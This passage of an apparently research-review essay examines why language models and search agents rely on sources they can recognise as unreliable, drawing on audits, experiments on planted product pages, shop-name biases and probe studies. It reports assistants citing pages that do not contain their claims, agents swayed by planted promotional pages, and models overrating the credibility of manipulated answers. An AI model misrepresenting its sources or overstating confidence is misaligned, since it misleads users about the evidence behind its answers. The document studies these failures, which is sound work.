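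These changes are fairly small. Among the most frequent websites, the median score was +15 for those an agent favoured and −18 for those it avoided, so much of the preference probably remained without the labels. The agents may have responded to clearer snippets or to useful details missing from the list of requirements, or recognised a website from its writing style.

In the other test, the researchers took a result from a favoured website and an equally good one from an avoided website, removed the names from the text, and swapped the addresses. The agent had to choose one. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, five of the agents chose a result when it carried the favoured address.

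| Agent's model | Products | Accommodation | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

The difference was positive for all 12 agents in all three domains, although a few of the accommodation figures could be due to chance. One of these is Gemini's, which is based on 15 pairs. Llama 4 Maverick chose the product with the favoured address about 82 per cent of the time, regardless of which product had it.

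The agents' reasoning suggests that missing prices are one cause of the preference. In one case, a user wanted a children's shirt for under $50 and neither listing gave a price. The agent chose the one with a Walmart address because of "typical Walmart pricing". Song and colleagues tested this explanation in five models by adding the same acceptable price to both products. The favoured shop's share of choices fell in every model, by 28 points in Tulu 3 8B but by only 3 in Qwen3.5-27B, which still chose it more than 93 per cent of the time. Missing prices therefore explain a good deal of the preference in some models and very little in others.

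Telling the models that a shop's address had no relation to the product's price made almost no difference, much as Khan and colleagues' instruction had failed with news outlets. Telling them that the avoided shop usually sold cheap products reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this only replaces one assumption about a shop with another that could be just as wrong.

Song and colleagues found that a label can change what an agent selects. They did not ask the agents to rate the websites, so their results don't show whether the change agrees with the agent's stated opinion.

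### A fault or a sensible use of reputation

Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but argue that no single ranking of sources is right in every context, because lobbyists can capture a public agency and people from marginalised groups may know things that official accounts leave out. They also cite Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment, in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A fixed rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would wrongly favour *Pravda* in that case.

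In Song and colleagues' data, a website's reputation is informative about the quality of its results. Among the 20 websites each agent saw most often, those whose results met more of the users' requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for papers. If an agent knew nothing about two results except which websites they came from, it would be right to prefer the one from the website with the better average.

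In practice the agent can also read the results. A source's good average is a reason to expect a good result, but it matters less once the agent can see whether this particular result meets the request. If a listing states the item's size, colour and price, the shop's usual record on those points adds nothing. The shop's name still matters for what the listing can't show, such as whether the shop sends what it advertised. Similarly, an editor can tell from a news article's text whether it is one-sided, but rarely whether its quotations are genuine, so the outlet's record is still useful for judging the quotations.

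Models can also learn to use a name as a shortcut. Song and colleagues trained three open models on 5,000 pairs of products in which one always met one more requirement than the other. The better product carried the name of a particular invented shop in 80 per cent of the pairs. The models could have chosen correctly from the descriptions alone, but they also learned to favour the shop. When both products were equally good, they chose the shop's product 70 to 75 per cent of the time, up from about half before training. They did not develop this preference when the better product carried the shop's name in only half of the training pairs.

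Using the shop's name to break a tie between products may not harm the user, and could help if the shop is better. The user is harmed when the name outweighs a difference between the products that the model can see. The training experiment tested only equal products, so it does not show whether the learned preference would outweigh such a difference.

A source's name often deserves much more weight for factual claims than it does in shopping. Nothing in the two tables about Sarah Kim shows which date is correct, so a model that ignored the registry's name would discard its only evidence. A model can therefore give a source's reputation too little weight as well as too much. The swapped addresses suggest that reputation gets too much weight in some product searches, while Ministral 8B gave it too little when it showed no preference among shops it had just ranked.

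## What search assistants and research agents read and cite

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided which sources a model would see. Auditors of a working search assistant don't control the sources. They ask the assistant questions, collect the links in its answers and rate the linked pages, which shows what users receive. But they seldom ask the assistant to rate those pages, so they can find bad citations without learning whether the model would also rate the pages as unreliable.

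### Four assistants and 100 false claims

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) audited GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in the second half of 2025. The researchers used a program that typed and clicked on the assistants' public websites as a user would. They tested 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim into six prompts, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who believed it. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check's scores and left out sites without a rating.

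| Assistant | Sources cited | Credible | Not credible | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8,416 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 12,103 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 3,592 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 4,587 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so even a rate of 2 per cent put a disinformation site into roughly one conversation in seven. Whether the user doubted or believed the claim made little difference. The largest change was in GPT-4o, whose share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8 to 2.7 per cent when the user believed the claim, though this could be due to chance.

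GPT-4o had its highest rate, 4.6 per cent, on the war in Ukraine, where all the claims came from Russian disinformation campaigns. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on this topic, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Some of the links may have been legitimate, because an answer that debunks a claim can reasonably link to the site that spread it. Vykopal and colleagues therefore also checked individual statements, setting aside those that only reported what others had claimed. Non-credible pages supported 3.2 per cent of GPT-4o's remaining statements about the war and 1.6 per cent of GPT-5's. Credible pages may also have supported some of these statements, so the figures are upper limits on the share that depended on a non-credible source.

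GPT-5 switched itself into a longer reasoning mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8 per cent of its sources were credible and 0.4 per cent were non-credible, compared with 69.8 and 2.2 per cent in the rest. The reasoning may have helped the model apply its knowledge of the sites. But GPT-5 may also have switched modes more often on questions for which good sources were easier to find.

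### Rating pages by type and by quality

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit that uses ordinary questions. The researchers took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask one another about subjects such as medicine, law and programming, and put each one to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They could download and score the pages behind 761,495 citations.

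GPT-4o-mini labelled the subject of each question and the type of page cited, and a fixed table gave a suitability score for each combination. A personal blog could count as suitable for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine. By this standard, 27.1 per cent of the citations led to an unsuitable page. For most models, the rate nearly doubled on high-stakes subjects such as medicine and finance.

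The researchers also compared each sentence with the page it cited, and found that 30.6 per cent of the citations misrepresented the page, usually because the page did not contain the claim. Models that chose suitable pages often misrepresented them. Only 8.0 per cent of GPT-5's citations led to an unsuitable page, but 42.3 per cent misrepresented the page. For Claude Haiku the figures were 30.1 and 12.3 per cent. When a cited page does not contain the claim, the model probably took the claim from its memory or from another page. GPT-5's many links to official institutions are therefore poor evidence that its answers were based on information from them.

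Vykopal and colleagues' results for GPT-5 look much better, with 84.5 per cent of its statements supported, but their test was easier to pass. A statement with several links passed if any one of them supported it, whereas Seo and colleagues scored every link separately.

A source's type is also only a rough guide to its reliability, since a careful doctor's blog fails on a medical question while an outdated government page passes. Still, models that give similar answers can cite very different types of sources. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

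*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 100 questions to 12 systems and had a language model score each of the 3,996 cited pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including factual accuracy, objectivity, the author's accountability and the site's reputation. GPT-5 came first with an overall score of 89 out of 100. Google's top five results scored 80, and Tavily, a search tool for developers, came last with 78. The language model's grading is based on only 45 pages that two students scored by hand. One of the researchers works for Gensee, whose search tool came third. The score for factual accuracy depends heavily on whether a page cites primary sources, which misleading pages can also do.

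GPT-5 came first in SourceBench and chose unsuitable pages least often in Seo and colleagues' audit, but it had the smallest share of credible sources in the audit by Vykopal and colleagues. The studies differed in their questions, standards and the product they tested. Seo and colleagues used the developer interface, while Vykopal and colleagues used the public website, where GPT-5 mostly answered without its reasoning mode. With that mode on, its share of credible sources almost matched Perplexity's. An audit result therefore applies to a model in a particular product and may not hold when the same model runs with other settings.

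### Whether the model or the search engine chose the source

Seo and colleagues found that the company providing the model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation between models in how suitable their sources were. Models from the same company differed little, even when one was larger or reasoned for longer. The researchers conclude that the search engine largely determines the choice of sources. If so, many bad citations come from a shortage of better search results, one of the four causes set out at the beginning, and the model's opinion of the sites has little effect on them.

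The statistic is not enough to support that conclusion, because models from one company also share training methods and probably similar instructions, and either could produce the same pattern. Models from the same company also differed somewhat. GPT-5's rate of unsuitable pages was 6.3 percentage points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-mini.

Jin and colleagues separated the effect of the search tool from that of reasoning by running DeepSeek models with different search tools. The sources scored 70.1 with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee when the model did not reason, and 75.8 and 74.1 when it did. A better search tool and a reasoning model each raised the score by about 6 points, but combining them brought no further gain. In one shopping query, Tavily's results covered only some of the user's requirements, and the reasoning model searched again for the rest. The differences are small and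 there were few tests, but the results suggest that a model can make up for a weak search tool by examining what the tool returns.

### Popular websites and reliable ones

Assistants also appear to select their sources with some care. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT cited 13 per cent of the pages its searches returned, Claude 20 per cent, DeepSeek 34 per cent and Grok 2 per cent. On every platform, the cited pages tended to come from higher-ranked websites than the search results as a whole. The few cited pages that had not appeared in the search results came from even higher-ranked websites.

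The ranking was Tranco, which orders websites by popularity, and Amani and colleagues treat a high position on it as a sign of authority. Popularity is a reasonable guide at the bottom of the list, where content farms, newly registered scam sites and fake local newspapers have few regular readers. An agent that avoids obscure websites will therefore avoid many bad ones.

Popularity is a much worse guide to reliability among the highest-ranked websites. Reddit and YouTube are among the most visited in the world, so an assistant that cited a Reddit thread instead of a regional hospital's page would look more careful by this measure. The rank also covers a whole website, so a medical school and a supplement seller that both post videos on YouTube get the same rank.

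Even a proper rating of a site's reputation is only a limited guide to the quality of a page. In Jin and colleagues' scores, a site's reputation correlated mainly with the accountability of its owners and authors, while a page's factual accuracy correlated with its relevance and objectivity. So Amani and colleagues' result shows that assistants favour prominent websites, and probably that they filter out some bad ones. It doesn't show that they favour reliable sources over equally prominent unreliable ones, which is the choice that would test their judgement.

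### Answers written from search snippets

Assistants often cite pages they have not opened. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied this with 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. In one test, dated 8 August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest GPT-5.6 model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, and linked to an article on PayPal's own website.

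The article was out of date, but an auditor who rated only the website would have passed this citation, because a company's own site is normally a good source on who runs the company.

When Luna used its normal web search, it opened no page in 53.6 per cent of cases. The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same fixed lists of ten results.

| Model | Searches with no page opened | Answers with a citation that contradicts them |
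|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 9.4% |

Luna's rate fell from 53.6 to 9.9 per cent although the model was the same, so the search system around a model strongly affects how much it reads. Across all seven configurations, 6.4 per cent of answers written from snippets alone were out of date, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model cited a page it had opened.

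Models may open the page less often on questions where they are prone to error anyway, so Walters and colleagues also supplied the page directly. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma without reasoning accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and it had opened no page in any of those cases. It never accepted the outdated claim when the same page was in its prompt. Qwen3-8B still made 8 errors in 49 with the page supplied, down from 16.

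These facts tested whether a source was current, but relying on snippets also matters for judging reliability. A model can recognise a familiar site from the address beside the snippet, but if it reads only the snippet from an unfamiliar site, it may not have assessed the source at all. If it calls the site unreliable when someone later shows it the page, the earlier citation was probably due to inattention.

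### Pages written to mislead

Chen and colleagues used planted product pages, which give models a stronger reason for suspicion. On average, the 13 models recommended the promoted product or service in 13.4 per cent of cases. Apparent agreement between different sources was especially effective. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 39 per cent with one fake source to 77 per cent with three distinct ones, while extra copies of one source made almost no difference. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a second copy from the same user swayed models almost as much as a second user did. The models they tested were mostly smaller and older, and had to answer with a single letter, which may explain the difference.

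For technology products, Chen and colleagues also had the models rate the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers without knowing whether the search results contained planted pages.

| Answer | The model's own rating | GPT-5.4-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the promoted product | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Did not recommend it | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The models rated their manipulated answers about twice as credible as the outside grader did. They still rated these answers lower than their other ones, which suggests that they could detect some of the weakness when rating them. Part of the difference may instead reflect which models gave the ratings, since the models fooled most often supplied more of the manipulated answers. The models also rated only the answers, not the pages behind them, so the ratings don't establish that a model distrusted a page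 and relied on it anyway.

An instruction to scrutinise and cross-check sources lowered the rate of bad recommendations in all three models that received it. The rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 per cent in MiniMax-M2.7. These models apparently had some ability to detect the planted pages but did not use it by default, although the instruction also told them what to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a promoted item in the main test, even without this instruction. It described some of the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results, so its answers were consistent with its judgement of the sources.

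### Public cases

Journalists have documented several cases of assistants citing doubtful sources. The best known involves Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopaedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. In January 2026, the Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. Topics included the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force and the life of the historian Richard Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that material from the site has also appeared in Claude's answers.

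Grokipedia is still a minor source. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the marketing-data company Ahrefs counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Not every citation of Grokipedia is a mistake. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, criticises its errors but credits it with finding details in obscure corners of the internet.

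The Grokipedia case is weak evidence of a knowledge-behaviour gap. Grokipedia was about three months old when the Guardian tested GPT-5.2, so the model may have learned too little about it in training to judge its reliability.

Websites that imitate local newspapers pose the same difficulty. In October 2026, the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about close races for the House of Representatives. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 of the responses, about half, cited a network of sites that promote Democratic candidates. When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. That site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. A model could not have detected the problem from the site's name alone, but it would have had good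 reason to doubt the site if it had looked at the other stories.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found a similar pattern in seven chatbots a month earlier. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 per cent of 168 answers about elections cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. That answer shows that a chatbot can cite such a site and still warn the reader, but the audit does not show whether the other chatbots lacked the information or left it out. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells reliability labels, but its result agrees with NPR's.

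The Russian outlets in Vykopal and colleagues' audit are more likely to show a real gap, because researchers and journalists had written about some of them and models could have learned their reputation. But Vykopal and colleagues did not ask the assistants about these outlets. There seems to be no well-documented public case in which the same version of an assistant called a source unreliable when asked and then relied on it without a warning. The closest example is Gemini's summary of the fan-fiction story, which comes from a laboratory test.

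Retracted scientific papers would make clearer test cases, because journals announce retractions publicly and on a known date. If a model can identify a paper as retracted but still presents it as sound evidence, neither ignorance of the retraction nor disagreement between rating lists can explain the citation.

### What an audit leaves open

Suppose an auditor finds that 100 of an assistant's 1,000 citations link to unreliable sites. If the model would call 90 of those sites unreliable when asked, most of the bad citations could be knowledge-behaviour gaps. If it would call only 10 of them unreliable, most come from ignorance. An auditor who has only the links will report that 10 per cent of citations are unreliable in both cases.

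Even the 90 would be an upper limit on the gaps among the citations, because the search may have returned nothing better for some of those questions, and in other answers the model may have warned the reader or cited the site only to show what it had published. To rule these out, the auditor needs the full answer, the search results and a record of which pages the model opened. Walters and colleagues had such records, which showed that the PayPal answer came from a snippet. The list of links in an ordinary chatbot's answer doesn't contain this information, and a gap won't appear in the list at all if the model used a site it rates as unreliable but cited only a respectable page.

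Audits are more useful for comparing products and finding where problems occur. They have repeatedly found doubtful sources in answers about war and elections, where people have a motive to create misleading websites and a model's unaided judgement is likely to be weakest. The model's own ratings of the sites, which are missing from the audits, are hard to add afterwards because companies update their assistants often, and an auditor who returns months later may be testing a different model.

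## Why the stated judgement often fails to control the answer

There are at least five possible reasons why a model relies on a site that it calls unreliable. It may never assess the site unless someone asks it to. It may assess the site and then repeat the page's claim anyway. Its training may have rewarded it for following whatever text it received. It may have learned to describe sources from one kind of text and to use them from another. Or its activations may contain information about the site that doesn't affect what it writes. More than one of these may be true of the same model, and even a complete record of its ratings and citations would not show which.

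Most of the relevant experiments use tasks other than judging sources, such as flawed science questions, medical triage and simple games, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match its knowledge. They can show that a mechanism exists in language models, but not how many bad citations it causes.

### Judgements that nobody asks for

A question about whether a site is reliable naturally leads to an assessment of the site. If the user instead supplies a page from the site and asks how many adults take magnesium tablets, the natural continuation is the figure on the page. The model can answer this question without assessing the site, so it may never do so.

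Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, found this pattern with flawed science questions. They collected about 15,800 questions with faults such as a false premise or missing information, and tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,000 of them, using three prompts. The first prompt only asked for an answer. The second also told the model to say so if a problem with the question prevented an answer. The third asked the model to judge whether the question had a problem. The table shows how often each model recognised the fault.

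| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

One question described decks of cards with 543 clubs, from which a player took 561 and returned 111. GPT-4 pointed out that nobody can hold more clubs than there are when asked to judge the question, but when asked for an answer, it did the arithmetic and replied "93". The researchers read 646 cases in which GPT-4 had recognised a fault only when asked to judge the question. In about 35 per cent of them, it had calculated without checking whether the situation was possible, and in about 25 per cent it had answered the part that made sense and ignored the rest.

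All 1,000 questions were faulty, so a model that objected to everything when asked to judge would have scored 100 per cent. When Pradhan and Goley asked six models to review statistical claims, the models did criticise every valid claim as well as the invalid ones. But Pradhan and Goley gave credit only to reviews that named the specific flaw, and they still found that models caught it far more often in reviews than in their chains of thought. In their public health scenario, an analyst reported an implausibly high correlation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified this flaw in 96 per cent of reviews when it saw the claim alone, but questioned the statistic in only 1.7 per cent of its chains of thought when the claim was part of a discussion among four sources. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 97 and 2.3 per cent.

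These low rates help explain why reasoning models have only a partial advantage. Reasoning models generally made fewer errors on the SMeL Test, and a long chain of thought lets a model assess a source before it answers, but the model may use its chain of thought for other things.

The assessment may be missing from the model's activations too. Pradhan and Goley trained probes to distinguish valid from impossible statistics in two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read a claim by itself, but the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56 when the models read the same kind of claim in the discussion. A simple probe can miss information, but these results suggest that the models did not check the numbers, rather than checking them and not reporting the result. An outlet's reputation may be different, because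 a model can recall it from the name without calculation.

The main objection to the view that models only need a prompt to apply their judgement is that prompting does not reliably work. Even with a hint, every model in Ahn and colleagues' test scored below 50 per cent. Pradhan and Goley told their models to check that each source's statistics were consistent. On a 0-to-1 scale, Opus 4.5's reliance on the analyst then fell from 0.67 to 0.43 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 when they were valid. Sonnet 4.5's reliance fell about as much for valid statistics as for impossible ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's hardly changed. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced selective doubt. That seems too pessimistic about Opus, whose reliance fell mainly when the statistics were impossible. The lack of a prompt could therefore explain much of Opus's failure, but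 little of Haiku's.

Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on its own judgements and answers so that it would first decide whether to diagnose a question or solve it. The model then recognised 67.8 per cent of the faulty questions without a hint, up from 10.8 per cent. Since the training answers came from Qwen itself, the training probably did more to change when the model used its knowledge than to add to it.

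People also fail to use what they know. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that participants rated statements they had read earlier in the experiment as truer than new ones, even when the statements contradicted something they knew, such as what a sari is. The paper calls this "knowledge neglect". It resembles the effect of repeated social media claims on models, but the causes may differ. Psychologists usually explain the human effect by the ease of reading familiar statements, and there is no evidence that this explanation applies to models.

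### Judgements that lose to the page

A model that has written that a page may be unreliable still has the page in its context and can copy figures from it. Models trained to continue text learn to repeat earlier names and numbers because real documents repeat them.

In one such case, on the SMeL Test, Gemini decided not to use the fan-fiction story without corroboration, but its summary did not follow that decision. Pradhan and Goley give other examples. In one chain of thought, Opus 4.5 called a confidence interval "extraordinarily narrow", yet described the analyst's figure as the most methodologically rigorous and adopted it exactly. OLMo 3.1 suspected "p-hacking" (trying analyses until one gives a striking result) but also adopted the figure, although the other three sources disagreed. When Opus questioned the statistic in the public health scenario, it still endorsed the analyst 89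 per cent of the time.

Copying is strongest in small models. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a game in which the player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown payoffs. The researchers wrote game histories in which one button appeared many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even when it paid badly, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14 per cent of the time. This copying may be related to how repeated claims overturned models' rankings of sources.

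The larger model had a different problem, in that it usually didn't follow its own correct calculations. Schmied and colleagues told it to use a standard rule that favours buttons with high payoffs or few tries, write out the calculation, and then choose. Its calculation identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. In those cases it chose that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64 per cent). The model had just written its judgement down, so a failure to recall it can't explain these choices.

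Simple copying doesn't explain this result well either. When the researchers had the model try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the rule. It could act on a calculation, but tended not to when that meant pressing an unfamiliar button. A similar preference for the familiar could affect how models use sources. A model that doubts the only page it has found must abstain or add a warning, and its training may have made a direct answer much more familiar than either.

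A judgement might also fade as the model writes. Pradhan and Goley trained another probe to tell a sound statistical method from irrelevant jargon. Between the end of the prompt and the end of the chain of thought, the probe's score fell from 0.83 to 0.64 in Qwen 32B and from 0.92 to 0.71 in OLMo. Pradhan and Goley connect this decline with the models' failure to act on their doubts. The link is uncertain because information can become harder to decode while behaviour improves, as it did in a grid-world experiment described below.

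### Training that rewards following supplied text

Developers who train a model to answer from documents usually supply documents that contain the correct answer. Training then rewards the model for following the document, whatever its source. If the reward depends only on whether the model follows the document, the model may learn to rely on sources it should ignore.

Guo and colleagues showed this in a very small transformer, the type of network used for language models. The network received an eight-digit number identifying one of 800 artificial questions, each with four possible answers. Sometimes it also received a hint from a weak or strong source, naming one of the answers. The weak source was right no more often than chance, and the strong one about 47.5 per cent of the time. The researchers first trained the network to weight each source correctly, which meant learning to add 0 to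 the log-odds of the weak source's answer and 1 to those of the strong source's answer.

The network then received equal reward for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source had given it, and a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. After 5,000 updates, the weak source substantially influenced the answers, although it still supplied no information. The strong source's influence remained larger.

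An identity shows where this influence comes from:

Δ = A + B − C

Here Δ is the trained network's response to a hint, measured as the change in log-odds when the hint appears. A is the same response before reward training. B is how much training changed the answer to the question with the hint, and C is how much it changed the answer to the same question without the hint. The identity is exact because both sides equal the difference between the trained network's answers with and without the hint.

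For the weak source, A is 0. With the reward and penalty that Guo and colleagues chose, ideal training would make B equal to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for both sources. If C were 0 and the weak source named an option that had a probability of 40 per cent, the probability would rise to 78 per cent when it should have stayed at 40. The strong source would raise it to 91 per cent instead of 64. The training adds the same amount to both sources, so the network still gives the better one more weight but gives both too much. Similarly, Qwen and Gemma gave a professor more weight than a dog but gave the dog far too much.

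In practice, C was not 0, because reward training also changed the network's answers to questions without hints. The training included no such questions, but the same weights produce those answers. The change made the network easier to influence on some questions than on others. Its responses to the two sources had a correlation of about 0.8 across questions, which fell to 0.32 when the researchers added C back. Reliance on a source, when measured against the answer given without it, therefore partly reflects how training changed that answer.

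The experiment shows that such a reward can produce reliance on a worthless source, but not that it did so in any real language model. Guo and colleagues call the mechanism a candidate, and they had no intermediate versions of Qwen or Gemma to examine. They also chose the 5,000-update version of the network because its responses looked like those of the language models, so the resemblance is not independent evidence.

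*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares models released after successive stages of training, and its results weaken the explanation. Much of the pattern is already present in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Merely mentioning an option made a base model more likely to choose it. A suggestion from a stranger described in the prompt as unreliable had about the same effect as a bare mention, while a professor's suggestion had an effect about one logit (a unit comparable to log-odds) larger. Later training made every family of models discount the unreliable stranger's suggestion slightly. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it also raised the influence of the professor and of the user's own opinion to between two and four logits above a mention. In the Llama 3.1 family, both stayed roughly the same.

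Later training can still make the problem worse. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found that the final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues in the prompt, by an amount that depended on the training recipe. Of two models built from the same Llama 3.1 base, the one tuned by Meta was about 15 percentage points less susceptible than the one trained with Tülu, an open recipe. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on example answers made four models sensitive to the same features of a passage. But the effect of the next stage, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, depended on how the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones.

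The tendency to follow supplied text seems to exist before training strengthens it. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) identified a direction in a model's activations before training the model to follow supplied text. Pushing the activations along this direction before this training made the model follow the text more, and the same direction could be used to suppress the gains from two of the training methods. Rewards therefore probably strengthen or weaken an existing tendency, which makes them a good explanation for why a model trusts every source too much but a poor one for how the habit began.

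### Separate lessons about sources

Models may learn how to describe sources from one part of their training text and how to use them from another. Media criticism, encyclopaedia entries and forum arguments contain opinions about newspapers. Most other text states a claim and treats it as true, often without naming a source. A model trained on both could learn that people call a certain tabloid unreliable and also learn to write as if the tabloid's claims were true, without learning much of a connection between the two.

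No study seems to have tested this directly. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, a plain warning that someone was unreliable hardly reduced that person's influence on the base models, which fits the idea. But the study did not ask the models to rate anyone, so it doesn't show that they failed to apply a judgement of their own.

Pradhan and Goley propose a similar explanation for statistics. In published text, a careful description of a method is a good sign that the work is sound, so a model can learn to trust such descriptions. Published statistics are almost never impossible, so the model has few chances to learn that an impossible figure should count against its source. The same may be true of unreliable websites. If training text rarely corrects a site's claims, the model has little reason to treat them differently from other claims.

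However, models do partly connect what they say about sources with how they use them. In most of Schuster and colleagues' comparisons, a model favoured the same source when asked about the sources as when choosing between them. Even the base models gave a professor's suggestion more weight than a bare mention. Learning to describe sources separately from learning to use them could leave the connection weak, but it evidently doesn't prevent one.

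In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the training text marked every definition with its source and supplied evidence of which source was right. Ordinary web text seldom does both. The experiment suggests that doing so could strengthen the link between a model's judgement of a source and its answers. But what the model learned didn't carry over to text in its context, so labelling training text might not be enough.

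### Information that does not reach the answer

A model's activations might encode that a page is unreliable without that information affecting its answer. Evidence for this kind of failure comes from tasks in which researchers can decode the information a model appears to represent and compare it with the model's behavior.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate what the model's activations indicated about its position, the key and the door. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value lost by the action it took:

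gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

Both values are calculated from the decoded beliefs. If moving right is worth 0.6 on average under those beliefs and moving left is worth 0.1, an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.5. An agent that is merely mistaken about its position can have a gap of zero, because its action may be the best one given its mistake.

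Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's beliefs and its actions was 0.467 when the researchers forced it to act at once, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But its beliefs also became harder to decode after reasoning, when the probe identified the exact position 13.1 per cent of the time, down from 34.8 per cent before. A drop in the probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a judgement has lost its influence.

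The size of the improvement is uncertain. Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's values separately before and after reasoning. On positions held back for testing, the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of actions before reasoning and 45 per cent after it. Random guessing among the four moves would predict 25 per cent. Some of the initial gap may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the model's preferences.

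The researchers also interrupted the chain of thought at many points and made the model choose an action. Its choice typically settled 49 per cent of the way through, usually hundreds of tokens before it appeared in the text. When the model changed its choice, it had seldom corrected a factual error first. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a best action to a worse one, it answered all six questions about its surroundings correctly both before and after the switch. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

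For a search agent, this suggests that a doubt about a source could come too late if the model has already settled on a figure. But text written into the chain of thought still had a strong effect. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the second-choice action was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given the action it would otherwise have taken less than 70 per cent probability. It switched 62.5 per cent of the time even when that probability was at least 95 per cent. So a model might be more likely to avoid a doubtful site if it clearly decides not to use it than if it only remarks that the site looks doubtful.

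Changing the activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Okcu and colleagues could decode how settled the model's choice was, but could not reliably change which action it chose. Other changes to the activations might have worked better.

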